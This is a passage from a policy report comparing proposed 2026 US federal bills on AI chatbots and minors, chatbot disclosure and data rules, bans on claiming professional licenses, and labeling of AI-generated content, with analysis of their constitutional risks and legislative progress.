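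The KIDS Act would order the National Institutes of Health to conduct a four-year study of chatbots and minors' mental health. The CHATBOT Act would give a similar task to the National Science Foundation, according to a one-page summary from the Senate Commerce Committee (2026). Both bills would set rules before the research could show whether they were the right ones.

### The GUARD Act: a ban with age checks

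The GUARD Act's ban covers only companions, but its definition of a companion is wider than the word suggests. Under the amended text, a chatbot is a companion if it simulates a sustained personal relationship or an emotional interaction, and does so in one of two ways:

- it persistently expresses affection or attachment, or takes part in conversations in which the user discloses emotions;
- it keeps up a persona and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

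Character.AI plainly fits the definition of a companion. ChatGPT is a harder case because it does not normally pose as a character. But people do tell it their troubles, and a court would have to decide whether a sympathetic reply simulates an emotional interaction. This matters because Raine's son used a general-purpose chatbot, while Garcia's son used one built for role-play. The House version of the bill, H.R. 8623, defines companions differently.

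Anyone who wanted to use a companion would need an account, and the company would have to verify that the account holder was an adult. A typed birth date would not be enough. The company could check a government ID, or rely on age information that a bank, an app store or the maker of the phone's operating system had already taken from one. It could also use any other "commercially reasonable" method that works, which could include software that estimates age from a face. The law would take effect 180 days after enactment, and on that day companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner passed the check. They would also have to repeat the check periodically.

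The bill also creates two crimes, which apply to chatbots generally, except narrow tools such as a store's customer service bot. The first is offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or shows them certain sexual images. The second covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to commit suicide, injure themselves or attack others. Each crime carries a fine of up to $250,000 but no prison term. Violating the ban or the rules on age checks or disclosures is a civil violation with the same maximum penalty.

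The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported a maximum fine of $100,000 and wrote that users would have to prove their age every time they talked to a companion. The amended text sets a higher maximum fine, which the law firm Covington also reports, and requires repeat age checks only periodically.

The U.S. Attorney General, not the FTC, would enforce the act. State attorneys general could ask a court to stop a violation but could not seek money, and families could not sue under the act. Whether a $250,000 penalty would deter a large company depends on how courts count violations. If each child's account counted as a separate violation, the total could rise quickly.

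### The CHATBOT Act: accounts run by parents

Senator Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act, S. 4407, is about children and their parents. A House bill with the same name, Representative Mullin's H.R. 7985, would instead stop companies in fields such as finance, health care and law from letting a chatbot imply that it holds a professional license.

Cruz introduced his bill in April 2026 with Senators Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Adam Schiff. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) would let a child under 13 use a chatbot only through a family account that a parent controls. For a teenager aged 13 to 17, the company would have to notify a parent and obtain verifiable consent before opening an account. The parent could choose a family account. If the parent consented without choosing one, the teenager's account would be fixed at the most protective settings.

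A family account would let parents limit the time a child spends with the chatbot, turn off notifications and purchases, and stop the chatbot from sending unprompted messages. Parents could also read a full record of every conversation and decide how long the chatbot remembers what the child tells it. They would receive an alert if the child tried to get around the controls. Companies could not use minors' personal data for targeted advertising.

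These duties apply only if the company knows that a user is a minor, or if a reasonable person would have known it from the circumstances. The bill expressly does not require companies to verify age or collect any new data about it. It covers only services whose primary function is to provide a chatbot, and it excludes educational products. It might therefore not cover a chatbot inside a social media app, where many teenagers are likely to encounter one.

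The FTC would enforce the bill and could seek civil penalties for a first violation. State attorneys general could also sue, including to seek compensation for residents.

In August the Senate Commerce Committee replaced the April text with a substitute and added two amendments from Senator Andy Kim, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The new version keeps the family accounts, the consent rule for teenagers and the protective defaults, according to the sponsors' account in the committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. They say it also includes a duty to make reasonable efforts to prevent chatbots from sharing obscene content with minors or materially assisting suicide, which would protect children even if their parents never look at the controls.

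### The SAFE BOTs Act: warnings and policies

The House took the lightest approach, passing the SAFE BOTs Act as Title IV of the KIDS Act (Congressional Record, 2026). The SAFE BOTs Act protects users under 17, so 17-year-olds count as adults, and it applies when a company knows or should have known a user's age.

A company would have to tell such a user that the chatbot is an AI system, both at the start of their first conversation and whenever they ask. If the user brought up suicide, the company would have to provide contact details for a crisis hotline. The chatbot could not falsely claim to be a licensed professional. The company would also need reasonable policies to make the chatbot suggest a break after three hours of continuous conversation, and to address sexual exploitation, gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol.

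The KIDS Act defines sexual exploitation by reference to existing crimes, such as enticing a minor or producing child pornography, so the required policies may not cover sexual role-play entirely in text. The policies also do not have to address self-harm. For a child in the position of Garcia's or Raine's son, the title's main response is the hotline. The title contains no parental controls for chatbots, although Roll Call listed them among the bill's contents.

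| | GUARD Act | CHATBOT Act | SAFE BOTs Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages protected | Under 18 | Under 18, with stricter rules under 13 | Under 17 |
| Age verification | Required for companions | Not required | Not required |
| May a teenager use a companion? | No | With a parent's consent | Yes |
| Parents' role | None | Consent and, in family accounts, control | None |
| Enforcement | U.S. Attorney General; states may seek court orders | FTC and states | FTC and states |

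### A 15-year-old opens a companion app

Suppose a 15-year-old downloads an app in which a chatbot plays her boyfriend.

The GUARD Act would require chatbot users to create an account and prove that they are adults. The company would have to block anyone the check identified as a minor, even if the minor's parents had no objection. A minor might still get in by using a parent's ID or because software misjudged their age, or might find a foreign app that ignores American law.

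Under the CHATBOT Act, a company's duties to a tenth-grade girl would depend on what she told its chatbot. If she gave her real age, the company would have to contact a parent and wait for consent. The parent could refuse, agree to an account with locked settings, or set up a family account and read the conversations. If she claimed to be 25, the company would have no duties to her under the act until it had reason to know she was younger. But if she then complained about her tenth-grade teachers every evening, the FTC could argue that a reasonable company would have realized she was a minor.

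Under the SAFE BOTs Act, a girl could start talking to an AI boyfriend at once. The app would tell her that he is an AI system and suggest a break after three hours of continuous use. The romantic conversations could continue, and nobody would have to tell her parents. If she gave a false age, the same uncertainty would arise as under the CHATBOT Act.

Suppose she then tells the chatbot that she wants to die. The SAFE BOTs Act would require the chatbot to give her the hotline details. The amended CHATBOT Act would require the company to have made reasonable efforts to stop its chatbot from helping her end her life. The GUARD Act relies on keeping her off the chatbot in the first place. If she had turned to a general-purpose chatbot instead, the company would commit a crime under that act only if it had known, or recklessly ignored, that the chatbot solicits, induces or coerces minors to harm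 themselves. A chatbot that responded sympathetically but never mentioned help would probably not meet that description.

Several other bills fall between these designs. The Kim-Husted bill, introduced in July, would let children use companion chatbots but require parental safeguards and forbid chatbots to encourage self-harm or engage in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). The child in the example could keep the account, but the chatbot could no longer act as a boyfriend. The CHAT Act (H.R. 7218 and S. 2714) also relies on parental controls, but the House version covers only chatbots whose primary purpose is companionship or something close to it, so it probably would not cover ChatGPT.

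The SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855), from Curtis and Schiff, is similar to the CHATBOT Act. It combines child safety and privacy duties with a larger role for parents, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In remarks published by his office, Curtis said that Cruz included several of the SAFE KIDS Act's ideas in the CHATBOT Act.

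### Privacy, anonymity and lost tools

The GUARD Act draws the sharpest criticism because companies would have to check every user's age to identify minors. An adult who wanted to talk to a companion chatbot about an addiction or an abusive marriage would first have to prove their age, perhaps with a passport or a bank record. Many people confide in chatbots because they feel anonymous, and age checks would lead some of them to stop.

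The amended text partly addresses this concern. Companies could collect only the minimum data needed, would have to encrypt it in transit, and could not sell or share it. If an app store had already verified a user's age, the chatbot company might never see an ID. But companies could keep the data for as long as they reasonably needed it to "maintain compliance," and repeated checks give them a reason to keep it for some time. A leak would also be worse if it connected a name to a conversation. More than 300,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok became public in 2025, and some already contained names and passwords.

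The other two bills do not require age checks, but critics expect companies to adopt them anyway. An analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wrote that under the KIDS Act, most services could no longer trust what users say about their age and would gather more information before anyone sued them. *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, makes the same argument about the Senate bill and describes age verification as a precondition for access.

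That overstates what the CHATBOT Act requires, since its April text expressly states that it creates no duty to verify ages. The prediction about how companies will behave is more convincing. A company that can be fined for failing to identify a 15-year-old will want proof of age, and the surest way to get it is to ask every user. Regulators could reduce this pressure by acting only in obvious cases, but neither bill requires them to.

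Senator Marsha Blackburn, the lead sponsor of the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, has answered similar criticism of that bill. She told colleagues in August that if companies say protecting children is impossible or too complicated, "quite honestly, we don't believe you," K-12 Dive reported. Her reply addresses whether companies can protect children, but not the privacy of the adults who would have to show identification.

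Another objection is that children would lose useful tools. EFF correctly points out that the GUARD Act has no parental consent option and no appeal for someone whose age the software gets wrong. It also warns that teenagers could lose help with homework and customer service. The customer service example is weak because the amended text excludes chatbots that cannot respond outside a narrow purpose. The homework example is stronger because a general-purpose chatbot can help with algebra and discuss a breakup in the same conversation. A company facing penalties of $250,000 per violation might exclude minors to avoid a dispute over whether its chatbot counts as a companion, although the bill would allow it to offer them a version that avoids emotional conversation.

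Hawley defended the GUARD Act's strictness when he introduced it, saying that Congress has "a moral duty to enact bright-line rules," as quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, his Democratic partner on the bill, argued at the committee vote that nobody can trust technology companies to follow their consciences. A clear ban has a practical advantage over reasonable policies, which a company writes for itself and a regulator examines only after something has gone wrong. But the bill's ban is less clear than Hawley suggests, because it depends on what counts as an emotional interaction.

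Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, makes a different argument against the ban. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, Ambrose argues that age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans have been ineffective on social media and that legislators are now copying them for chatbots. ITIF prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. The CHATBOT Act is close to this approach, apart from its consent requirement.

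Parental control also has drawbacks. It works best for children whose parents have the time and skill to use it, and it depends on parents being safe people to tell. A teenager who wanted to ask about her sexuality or about violence at home might not do so if a parent could read the transcript. Under the CHATBOT Act, the parent alone would choose between a family account and one with locked settings.

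Companies have focused on which products a law covers. McQue reports that Google and other technology companies have helped write state chatbot bills while trying to exempt some of their key products. In Congress, the CHATBOT Act would cover only services whose primary function is a chatbot, and the SAFE BOTs Act has a similar exception for incidental chat functions. These limits could leave the largest social networks with no new duties.

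### What the courts have allowed

No federal law requires chatbots to check users' ages, so courts have not ruled on such a requirement. The closest Supreme Court decision is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), which upheld a Texas law requiring pornography websites to verify their visitors' ages. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law survives if it advances an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

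The ruling may not help the chatbot bills much because it concerned material that is obscene for minors, which they have no constitutional right to see. Outside that category, some courts have applied strict scrutiny to limits on minors' access to online platforms and found them unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). Strict scrutiny requires the government to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws meet that standard. Courts have also recognized that age checks burden adults, who have a right to receive lawful speech.

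The GUARD Act is the most vulnerable of the three bills to a First Amendment challenge. Most conversations with a companion chatbot are not obscene, and the bill defines companions partly by what they say, so a chatbot can qualify by expressing affection. The drafters evidently expected a challenge, because the bill's findings describe protecting children from companions as a "compelling governmental interest." Courts need not accept that description. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed that the games were correlated with aggression, not that they caused it. Current research on companions has a similar weakness, which makes the ban harder to defend in court.

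The government would have some good arguments. Unlike a video game from 2011, a companion chatbot answers a particular child, stores what she said and may discourage her from leaving. Courts also have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as protected speech at an early stage of Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI.

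Courts have held that some limits on design features do not restrict speech, which would help the CHATBOT Act's rules on notifications and rewards. Its consent rule is more vulnerable because the Court in *Brown* also doubted that a state may require parental permission before minors can hear speech. The SAFE BOTs Act should be the easiest to defend. It would make companies disclose that a chatbot is an AI system, and courts often apply a lenient test when a law requires a company to state plain facts about its own product.

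The bills that require less of companies therefore seem more likely to survive a court challenge. The GUARD Act does have a clause that would keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down one part, so its criminal provisions might outlast its ban.

### Why the House and Senate have not agreed

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22–0 on April 30, 2026. Representatives Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the House version the same day, according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. The Senate bill has been eligible for a floor vote since May 11.

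The KIDS Act, which combines 12 bills, had a more difficult start but advanced further. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it in March on a party-line vote. The committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, then negotiated changes with its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone. The House passed the revised bill on June 29 by 267 votes to 117, 11 more than the two-thirds majority that the faster procedure requires.

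State law was one of the main subjects of the negotiation. The revised bill would set a federal floor, a minimum standard that states may exceed. It would displace a state law only where the two conflict, and it expressly preserves state contract, injury and product liability law, according to the Congressional Research Service. The GUARD Act likewise leaves in place any state law that protects chatbot users at least as well. More than ten states have passed chatbot laws, most of which take effect in 2027 or later, and a federal ceiling would have overridden much of this legislation. A floor does not make state rules uniform, so it does not resolve ITIF's complaint about a patchwork.

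These concessions did not satisfy the Senate. A week before the House vote, Blumenthal called the revised bill "dead in the Senate," according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). Senators objected mainly to the House version of the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate version would impose a duty of care, requiring platforms to take reasonable care that their design features do not harm minors, while the House version would require only reasonable policies that address certain harms. Blackburn called the House version "toothless" and "a pale imitation" in August, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills*.

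That dispute, which has stalled the House's chatbot rules, is largely about social media. The section of the House bill that lacks a duty of care covers platforms whose main purpose is sharing users' posts, so it generally wouldn't apply to a standalone companion app.

Even if that argument were settled, Congress would still have to choose among three approaches to chatbots. On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act by voice vote, along with the Kids Online Safety Act and two other bills on AI and children. One covers toys. The other, Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, would limit manipulative design and keep minors' data out of AI training. The committee removed that bill's private right of action at the markup, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). A fifth bill, which would require age verification for pornography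 sites, stalled after a 15–13 vote because too few members were present (Liu, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, 2026).

The Senate now has two chatbot bills with unanimous committee support that conflict on whether teenagers may use AI companions with their parents' approval. Senators could reconcile them by banning companions for minors and using family accounts for every other chatbot, but they would need to define companions more precisely than the GUARD Act does. At least two sponsors of the CHATBOT Act, Cruz and Schiff, do not seem to regard the bills as rivals, since they also sit on the Judiciary Committee and voted there for the GUARD Act.

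In June the White House offered to support online safety bills and federal age verification if Congress blocked state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026). The offer conflicts with the KIDS Act and the GUARD Act, which both include protections for state law.

By October, members had still not agreed on the competing children's bills. According to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026), some hoped for a combined package after the elections, including Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who wanted it to set a minimum age for social media. In mid-November, attention turned to the annual defense bill. Mollenkamp reported that a package of amendments to the Senate's version includes a measure from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin that would let more victims of child sexual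 abuse sue online platforms. The measure would not restrict children's use of chatbots.

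## Telling people when they are dealing with AI

The SAFE BOTs Act would require a chatbot to tell children that it is an AI system. Members of Congress use "transparency" for this and two other duties, so a company might have to do any of three things: tell users that they are talking to a machine, mark images or recordings made by AI, or explain what it does with people's conversations. Meeting one duty does not satisfy the others, so a company could tell users that its chatbot is a machine and still sell their conversations without telling them.

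| What the company discloses | Who must disclose it | To whom | When | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other party is a machine | Companies that offer chatbots or use them for customer service | The user or customer | Before the first reply; in some bills also at intervals or on request | Notice in the conversation |
| AI made the content | Companies that offer AI generators, then large platforms | Anyone who sees or hears it | When the generator creates it and when a platform shows it | Visible label, hidden data or both |
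| How the company uses conversations | Companies that offer chatbots | The user, or a minor's parent | Before the use that needs consent | Separate request for consent |

Other bills set disclosure rules for particular settings, such as AI phone calls and texts or personalized prices.

### The People-First Chatbot Act

The *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), H.R. 9619, covers chatbot notices and data and protects adults as well as children. Representatives Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Greg Casar of Texas, both Democrats, introduced it on July 9, 2026.

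A company would have to tell users they are talking to a chatbot before the chatbot's first reply, every hour after that, and whenever they ask whether it is a real person. The notice would have to be in the language of the conversation and at least as large as any other text on the screen. A business that uses a chatbot for customer service would have to say so at the start of each conversation and, on request, immediately transfer the customer to a person in the United States. That rule may not cover many simple customer service bots, because the bill's definition of a chatbot excludes software that cannot respond outside a narrow purpose.

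The company also could not suggest that the chatbot's answers come from a licensed health, legal or accounting professional or a certified financial planner, or that they are equivalent to answers from one. It could not describe conversations as confidential either. People may confide in a chatbot as they would in a lawyer, but the law generally does not protect those conversations in the same way.

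Neither ban is expressly limited to false claims, so a telehealth company whose doctors check every answer might be unable to advertise that fact. A court could read the bans more narrowly because their heading refers to "misleading information," but adding the word "falsely" to the text would be safer.

The rules on data would bar a company from selling conversations, using them to choose or tailor advertisements, or normally keeping them for more than five years. The company could train a model on an adult's conversations only after getting consent through a separate, plainly worded request that makes refusing as easy as agreeing. Accepting general terms of service would not count as consent, and the company could not charge more or offer a worse product to someone who refused.

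The bill would bar companies from training models on minors' conversations and require a parent's consent to process those conversations for almost any other purpose. Because processing includes any use of what a user types, a chatbot could hardly answer a 16-year-old without a parent's permission. The bill therefore seems to contain a parental consent rule as broad as the one in Senator Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act, although the rule appears among the privacy provisions.

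Users could download their conversations and have the company delete them. But deletion does not remove what a model has already learned from a conversation, and the bill does not require companies to retrain their models. An adult who agreed to let a company train on their conversations and later regretted it would therefore have little recourse.

The FTC could seek fines for a first violation, and states could sue on behalf of their residents. Injured users could sue for their actual losses or for up to $10,000 per violation of the data rules, whichever was greater. For missing notices and claims of expertise or confidentiality, the $10,000 limit would cover all violations together, so a user could not collect $10,000 for each hourly notice the company skipped. A court could increase an award up to fivefold if the company acted knowingly. The bill would set a federal minimum that states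 could exceed.

Much of the text of Foushee's bill comes from a model bill written mainly for state legislatures by three advocacy groups: the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and Fairplay, which campaigns on children's issues. The June version, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), contains the same hourly notice and the same limits on advertising, training and storage. Foushee's bill adds the right to deletion and the customer service rule, and it doubles the model's $5,000 awards. It is narrower in other respects, since the model covers every licensed profession in a state and its definition of a chatbot has no exception for narrow tools.

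Supporters of the House bill include the American Federation of Teachers and the Institute for Family Studies, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Celebrates House Introduction of the People-First Chatbot Act* (2026). The bill is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and PolicySoup's bill-tracking page *H.R. 9619* (2026) lists only Democratic support.

### Claims to hold a professional license

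Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, has proposed the CHATBOT Act, H.R. 7985, which would stop companies from offering a chatbot whose output implies that the chatbot holds a professional license. The bill would also bar them from falsely suggesting that a licensed person wrote or checked an answer, and the same rules would apply to advertising. Mullin accepts that chatbots may become valuable tools for professionals but warns that they can give misleading advice on sensitive subjects, according to the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Stop AI Chatbots from Impersonating Doctors, Lawyers* (2026).

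The bill judges a chatbot's words by how a "reasonable user" would understand them, whatever the company intended. A chatbot would break the rule, even without using the word "license," if it mentioned invented qualifications or experience, or gave "authoritative and conclusive" advice of a kind that people normally get only from a professional.

When a user asks about a psychiatric drug, a chatbot that lists the drug's common side effects is giving general information, which the bill allows. If it claims to have treated hundreds of patients with the drug, it implies that it has a license. If it makes no such claim but tells the user to halve the dose tonight, a court might still find a violation, even if the advice was medically sound, because the instruction is conclusive and fits that user's situation.

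The test would help with the chatbot that falsely claims to be a licensed therapist. Under existing law, the company can argue that the software made the claim, not the company, but Mullin's bill would make the company responsible for the output. The company could still argue that no reasonable user would believe the claim, especially if an on-screen notice identifies the chatbot as AI. The bill does not specify whether the reasonable user is an average adult or someone in distress.

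The bill also has a drafting flaw. The word "and" joins the ban on implying a license to the ban on inventing a human professional, so a company could argue that it breaks the law only by doing both. That reading would defeat much of the bill's purpose. Replacing "and" with "or" would remove the doubt.

The bill covers health and social care, finance and insurance, law, and accounting, but not engineering or veterinary medicine. The FTC and the states would enforce it, and injured users could sue for their financial losses or up to $5,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Courts could triple that sum for knowing violations. A user who gave up real treatment might have no financial loss to prove, so users would often rely on the award of up to $5,000 instead. Mullin introduced the bill in March 2026 with six other Democrats, and Steptoe had recorded no further progress by August 3.

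The *Senior Chatbot Protection Act* (2026), S. 5117, from Senators Mark Kelly (D-Arizona) and Jim Justice (R-West Virginia), would go further. Besides banning false claims of a license, it would require companies to disclose whether a human oversees a conversation. Their chatbots would also have to recognize when someone is seeking personal guidance on a high-stakes decision and make certain disclosures. Despite the bill's title, its main duties are not limited to chatbots for older people.

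### Labels on AI-made content

The labeling bills try to attach the disclosure to the content, because a fake video can reach millions of people who never used the tool that made it. A notice in a chatbot reaches only the person using it.

The most detailed of these bills is the *AI Labeling Act of 2026*, S. 4915. It would require labels on images, video and audio that AI has created or substantially changed, but only if AI affects the meaning and a reasonable person would believe the content was not AI-generated. A realistic AI-generated video of an actor praising a dental plan would need a label, but a cartoon dragon or a photograph whose colors AI had brightened would not. The labeling requirement does not cover text.

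Companies that offer AI generators would have to add a visible or audible label and a machine-readable record to their output. The record, a form of provenance data (information about a file's origin and history), would identify the AI system, its version, and the date and time, but would not have to name the user. Companies would also have to ensure that people had access to a tool for detecting their generators' output.

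Large platforms would have to look for the record, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated, and leave the record in place. These duties would apply to social networks, search engines and similar services with at least 10 million monthly users in the United States or more than $1.5 billion in annual revenue. The platforms would also have to combat the "liar's dividend," the advantage a dishonest person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as AI-made.

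The FTC would enforce the labeling duties. The U.S. attorney general, the states, and AI companies or platforms that suffered harm could sue people who falsify labels or sell tools for removing them, but deceived consumers could not. Damages would reach $25,000 per violation, and up to three times that for repeat offenders.

The machine-readable record would have to work with technical standards that a federal working group might take about 15 months to publish, but the bill does not expressly delay the labeling duty until then. The same group would study how labels affect consumers, so companies would have to start labeling before the results were known.

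Foushee's *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* has two versions. The April version, H.R. 8479, would require generators to add machine-readable disclosures to files and large platforms to show those disclosures to users. The disclosure in the file could be invisible. The May version, H.R. 8893, drops these requirements and would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set up task forces to help develop technical standards.

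Several other bills take different approaches:

- The Spot the Fakes Act, H.R. 9578, would require whoever "owns or controls" AI-generated content to label it, which could include ordinary people who make pictures with AI.
- The COPIED Act, S. 1396, would ban removing provenance data to help deceive customers, and would require consent before anyone trained AI on material carrying that data, according to congress.wiki's *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act*, an unofficial summary.
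- The REAL Act, H.R. 6571, covers AI content that federal officials publish. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, notes that it exempts content that agency staff have reviewed before publication.

### How a label gets lost

Suppose someone uses a popular AI service to make a video of a famous doctor recommending a fake cure. The service labels the video in one corner and records its origin in the metadata, the descriptive information that accompanies the file.

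The person crops out the corner, plays the video on one screen and records it with a phone. The phone creates a new file whose metadata contains nothing about AI, so when the person uploads it to a social network, the network finds no record of AI use. Under the AI Labeling Act or H.R. 8479, the network has to label the video only if it finds such a record, so viewers see no warning. The person may have broken the ban on removing labels, but someone would have to identify them before the ban could be enforced.

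Metadata can also disappear without bad intent, because many apps discard it when they compress a file. A cryptographic signature can reveal that someone has altered the metadata, but it cannot stop anyone from deleting it.

Two other techniques last longer than metadata. A watermark hides a signal in the image or sound, so it can survive copying, though heavy editing may weaken it. A digital fingerprint is a code calculated from the content and kept in a database. A platform can recalculate the code and look for a match even after the metadata is gone, but a copy that has been changed enough may not match. Using metadata, watermarks and fingerprints together would catch more copies than using any one of them.

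None of these techniques helps if the generator never adds a mark. A determined scammer can run freely available software and disable its labeling feature. Labels may also make unlabeled fakes more convincing, because viewers who are used to labels could assume that a video without one is real. The bills would probably work better for honest users and careless sharing than against organized fraud.

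### Whether disclosure changes what people believe

People need some help recognizing AI-generated content. The findings in H.R. 8479 cite a 2022 study in which participants correctly told real images from deepfakes only 62% of the time, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. But recent experiments suggest that knowing something came from AI often does little to reduce its influence.

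In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved, how accurate participants thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

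A message can contain a good argument whoever wrote it, so that result is not necessarily a failure of the label. But a fake confession should lose its value as evidence once people know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in three experiments with 673 participants in total, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. Participants watched a deepfake of someone admitting to a crime or other wrongdoing, sometimes after a warning that it was fake. Most people still relied on the video when judging guilt, including some who believed the warning. The framing of the task may explain part of the effect.

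Researchers have tested emotional reliance less directly. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers did not control how much each person used it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. All the participants knew they were talking to an AI system, which suggests that knowing this does not prevent dependence. The study did not test whether an hourly reminder would reduce dependence.

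These results weaken the claim that disclosure protects people from manipulation. But people may still want to know whether they are talking to a machine, and a customer who knows can ask for a human. A machine-readable record could also help a platform or investigator trace a fake, whatever effect the visible label has on viewers.

### Fatigue, compelled speech and safer products

Critics of frequent notices worry that people will stop reading them, as many have with requests to accept cookies. This objection applies especially to the People-First Chatbot Act, since someone who uses a chatbot at work all day would see the same large notice every hour. Other bills are more selective. The *Conversational AI Services Act* (2026), H.R. 9757, from Iowa Republican Mariannette Miller-Meeks, would base one disclosure requirement on whether a reasonable person would think they were talking to a human.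 For minors, it would require a notice at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours. The AI Labeling Act would let the FTC exempt trivial content.

The constitutional objection to these disclosure requirements is that they would force companies to speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may generally require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services to prevent deception, unless the requirement is unduly burdensome. A short statement that a chatbot is AI should pass that test.

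The size and frequency of notices could still make them vulnerable in court. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes, partly because its label would have filled the screen of a satirical video. That law required the label's type to be as large as the largest other text. The People-First Chatbot Act applies the same rule to chatbots. The rule is less intrusive there, but a smaller notice would be easier to defend. Labels on videos raise a harder question because they can alter an artist's or satirist's own work, and the AI Labeling Act has no express exemption for parody.

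A more basic objection is that a company can give a notice instead of making its product safer. It could tell a lonely teenager every hour that a chatbot is not human while designing the chatbot to keep the teenager talking. It might later use those notices to argue in court that the user knew the risks. Winters and colleagues try to avoid this by treating chatbots as products and combining notices with limits on harmful features. Foushee's bill also combines notices with such limits and preserves users' other legal claims, but it does not declare chatbots to be products. The objection is stronger against bills that require only a notice. The best reply is that a notice costs little and Congress can add safety duties later, but legislators may feel less pressure to do so after passing a notice requirement.

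### Support from both parties, but little progress

Disclosure appeals to both parties because it leaves the choice to the consumer and bans no product. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said in support of the AI Labeling Act that "if any digital content is made by AI, it should be labeled" (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). John Curtis, a Utah Republican, argued that the bill would help consumers make informed decisions.

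The table shows how far the main bills have got.

| Bill | Parties of main sponsors | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|
| People-First Chatbot Act (H.R. 9619) | Democratic | Introduced July 9, 2026 |
| Mullin's CHATBOT Act (H.R. 7985) | Democratic | Introduced March 18, 2026 |
| Senior Chatbot Protection Act (S. 5117) | Both | Introduced |
| Conversational AI Services Act (H.R. 9757) | Republican | Introduced |
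| AI Labeling Act (S. 4915) | Both | Introduced June 24, 2026 |
| Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act, with duties on companies (H.R. 8479) | Democratic | Introduced April 23, 2026 |
| Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act, standards only (H.R. 8893) | Both | Approved by House Science Committee, June 25, 2026 |
| Spot the Fakes Act (H.R. 9578) | Both | Introduced July 2, 2026 |
| COPIED Act (S. 1396) | Both | Introduced |
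| REAL Act (H.R. 6571) | Both | Introduced |

The two versions of Foushee's labeling bill suggest why so few have moved. According to Congress Docket, the version that would bind companies went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, with no action shown after the day it was introduced. The version limited to standards went only to the Science Committee, which approved it 35–0 about five weeks later. *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026), from Foushee's office, lists Adobe and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA among that version's supporters. Members readily agree that people should be able to recognize AI content, but a bill that makes particular companies pay for it needs another committee's approval and gives those companies a reason to resist.

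Enforcement also divides the parties. The People-First Chatbot Act and Mullin's bill, which have only Democratic sponsors, would let consumers sue. The AI Labeling Act, which has a Republican sponsor, would not. Companies have little to gain from the two Democratic chatbot bills because both would leave stricter state rules in place. State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

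Disclosure requirements have advanced further as part of children's bills. The KIDS Act and the GUARD Act both require chatbots to identify themselves as AI. Leaders have a more urgent reason to schedule a vote on child safety than on labeling, but putting disclosure in these bills means that harder disputes can delay it, such as the one over social media that has stalled the KIDS Act.

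## Penalties and platform duties against AI scams

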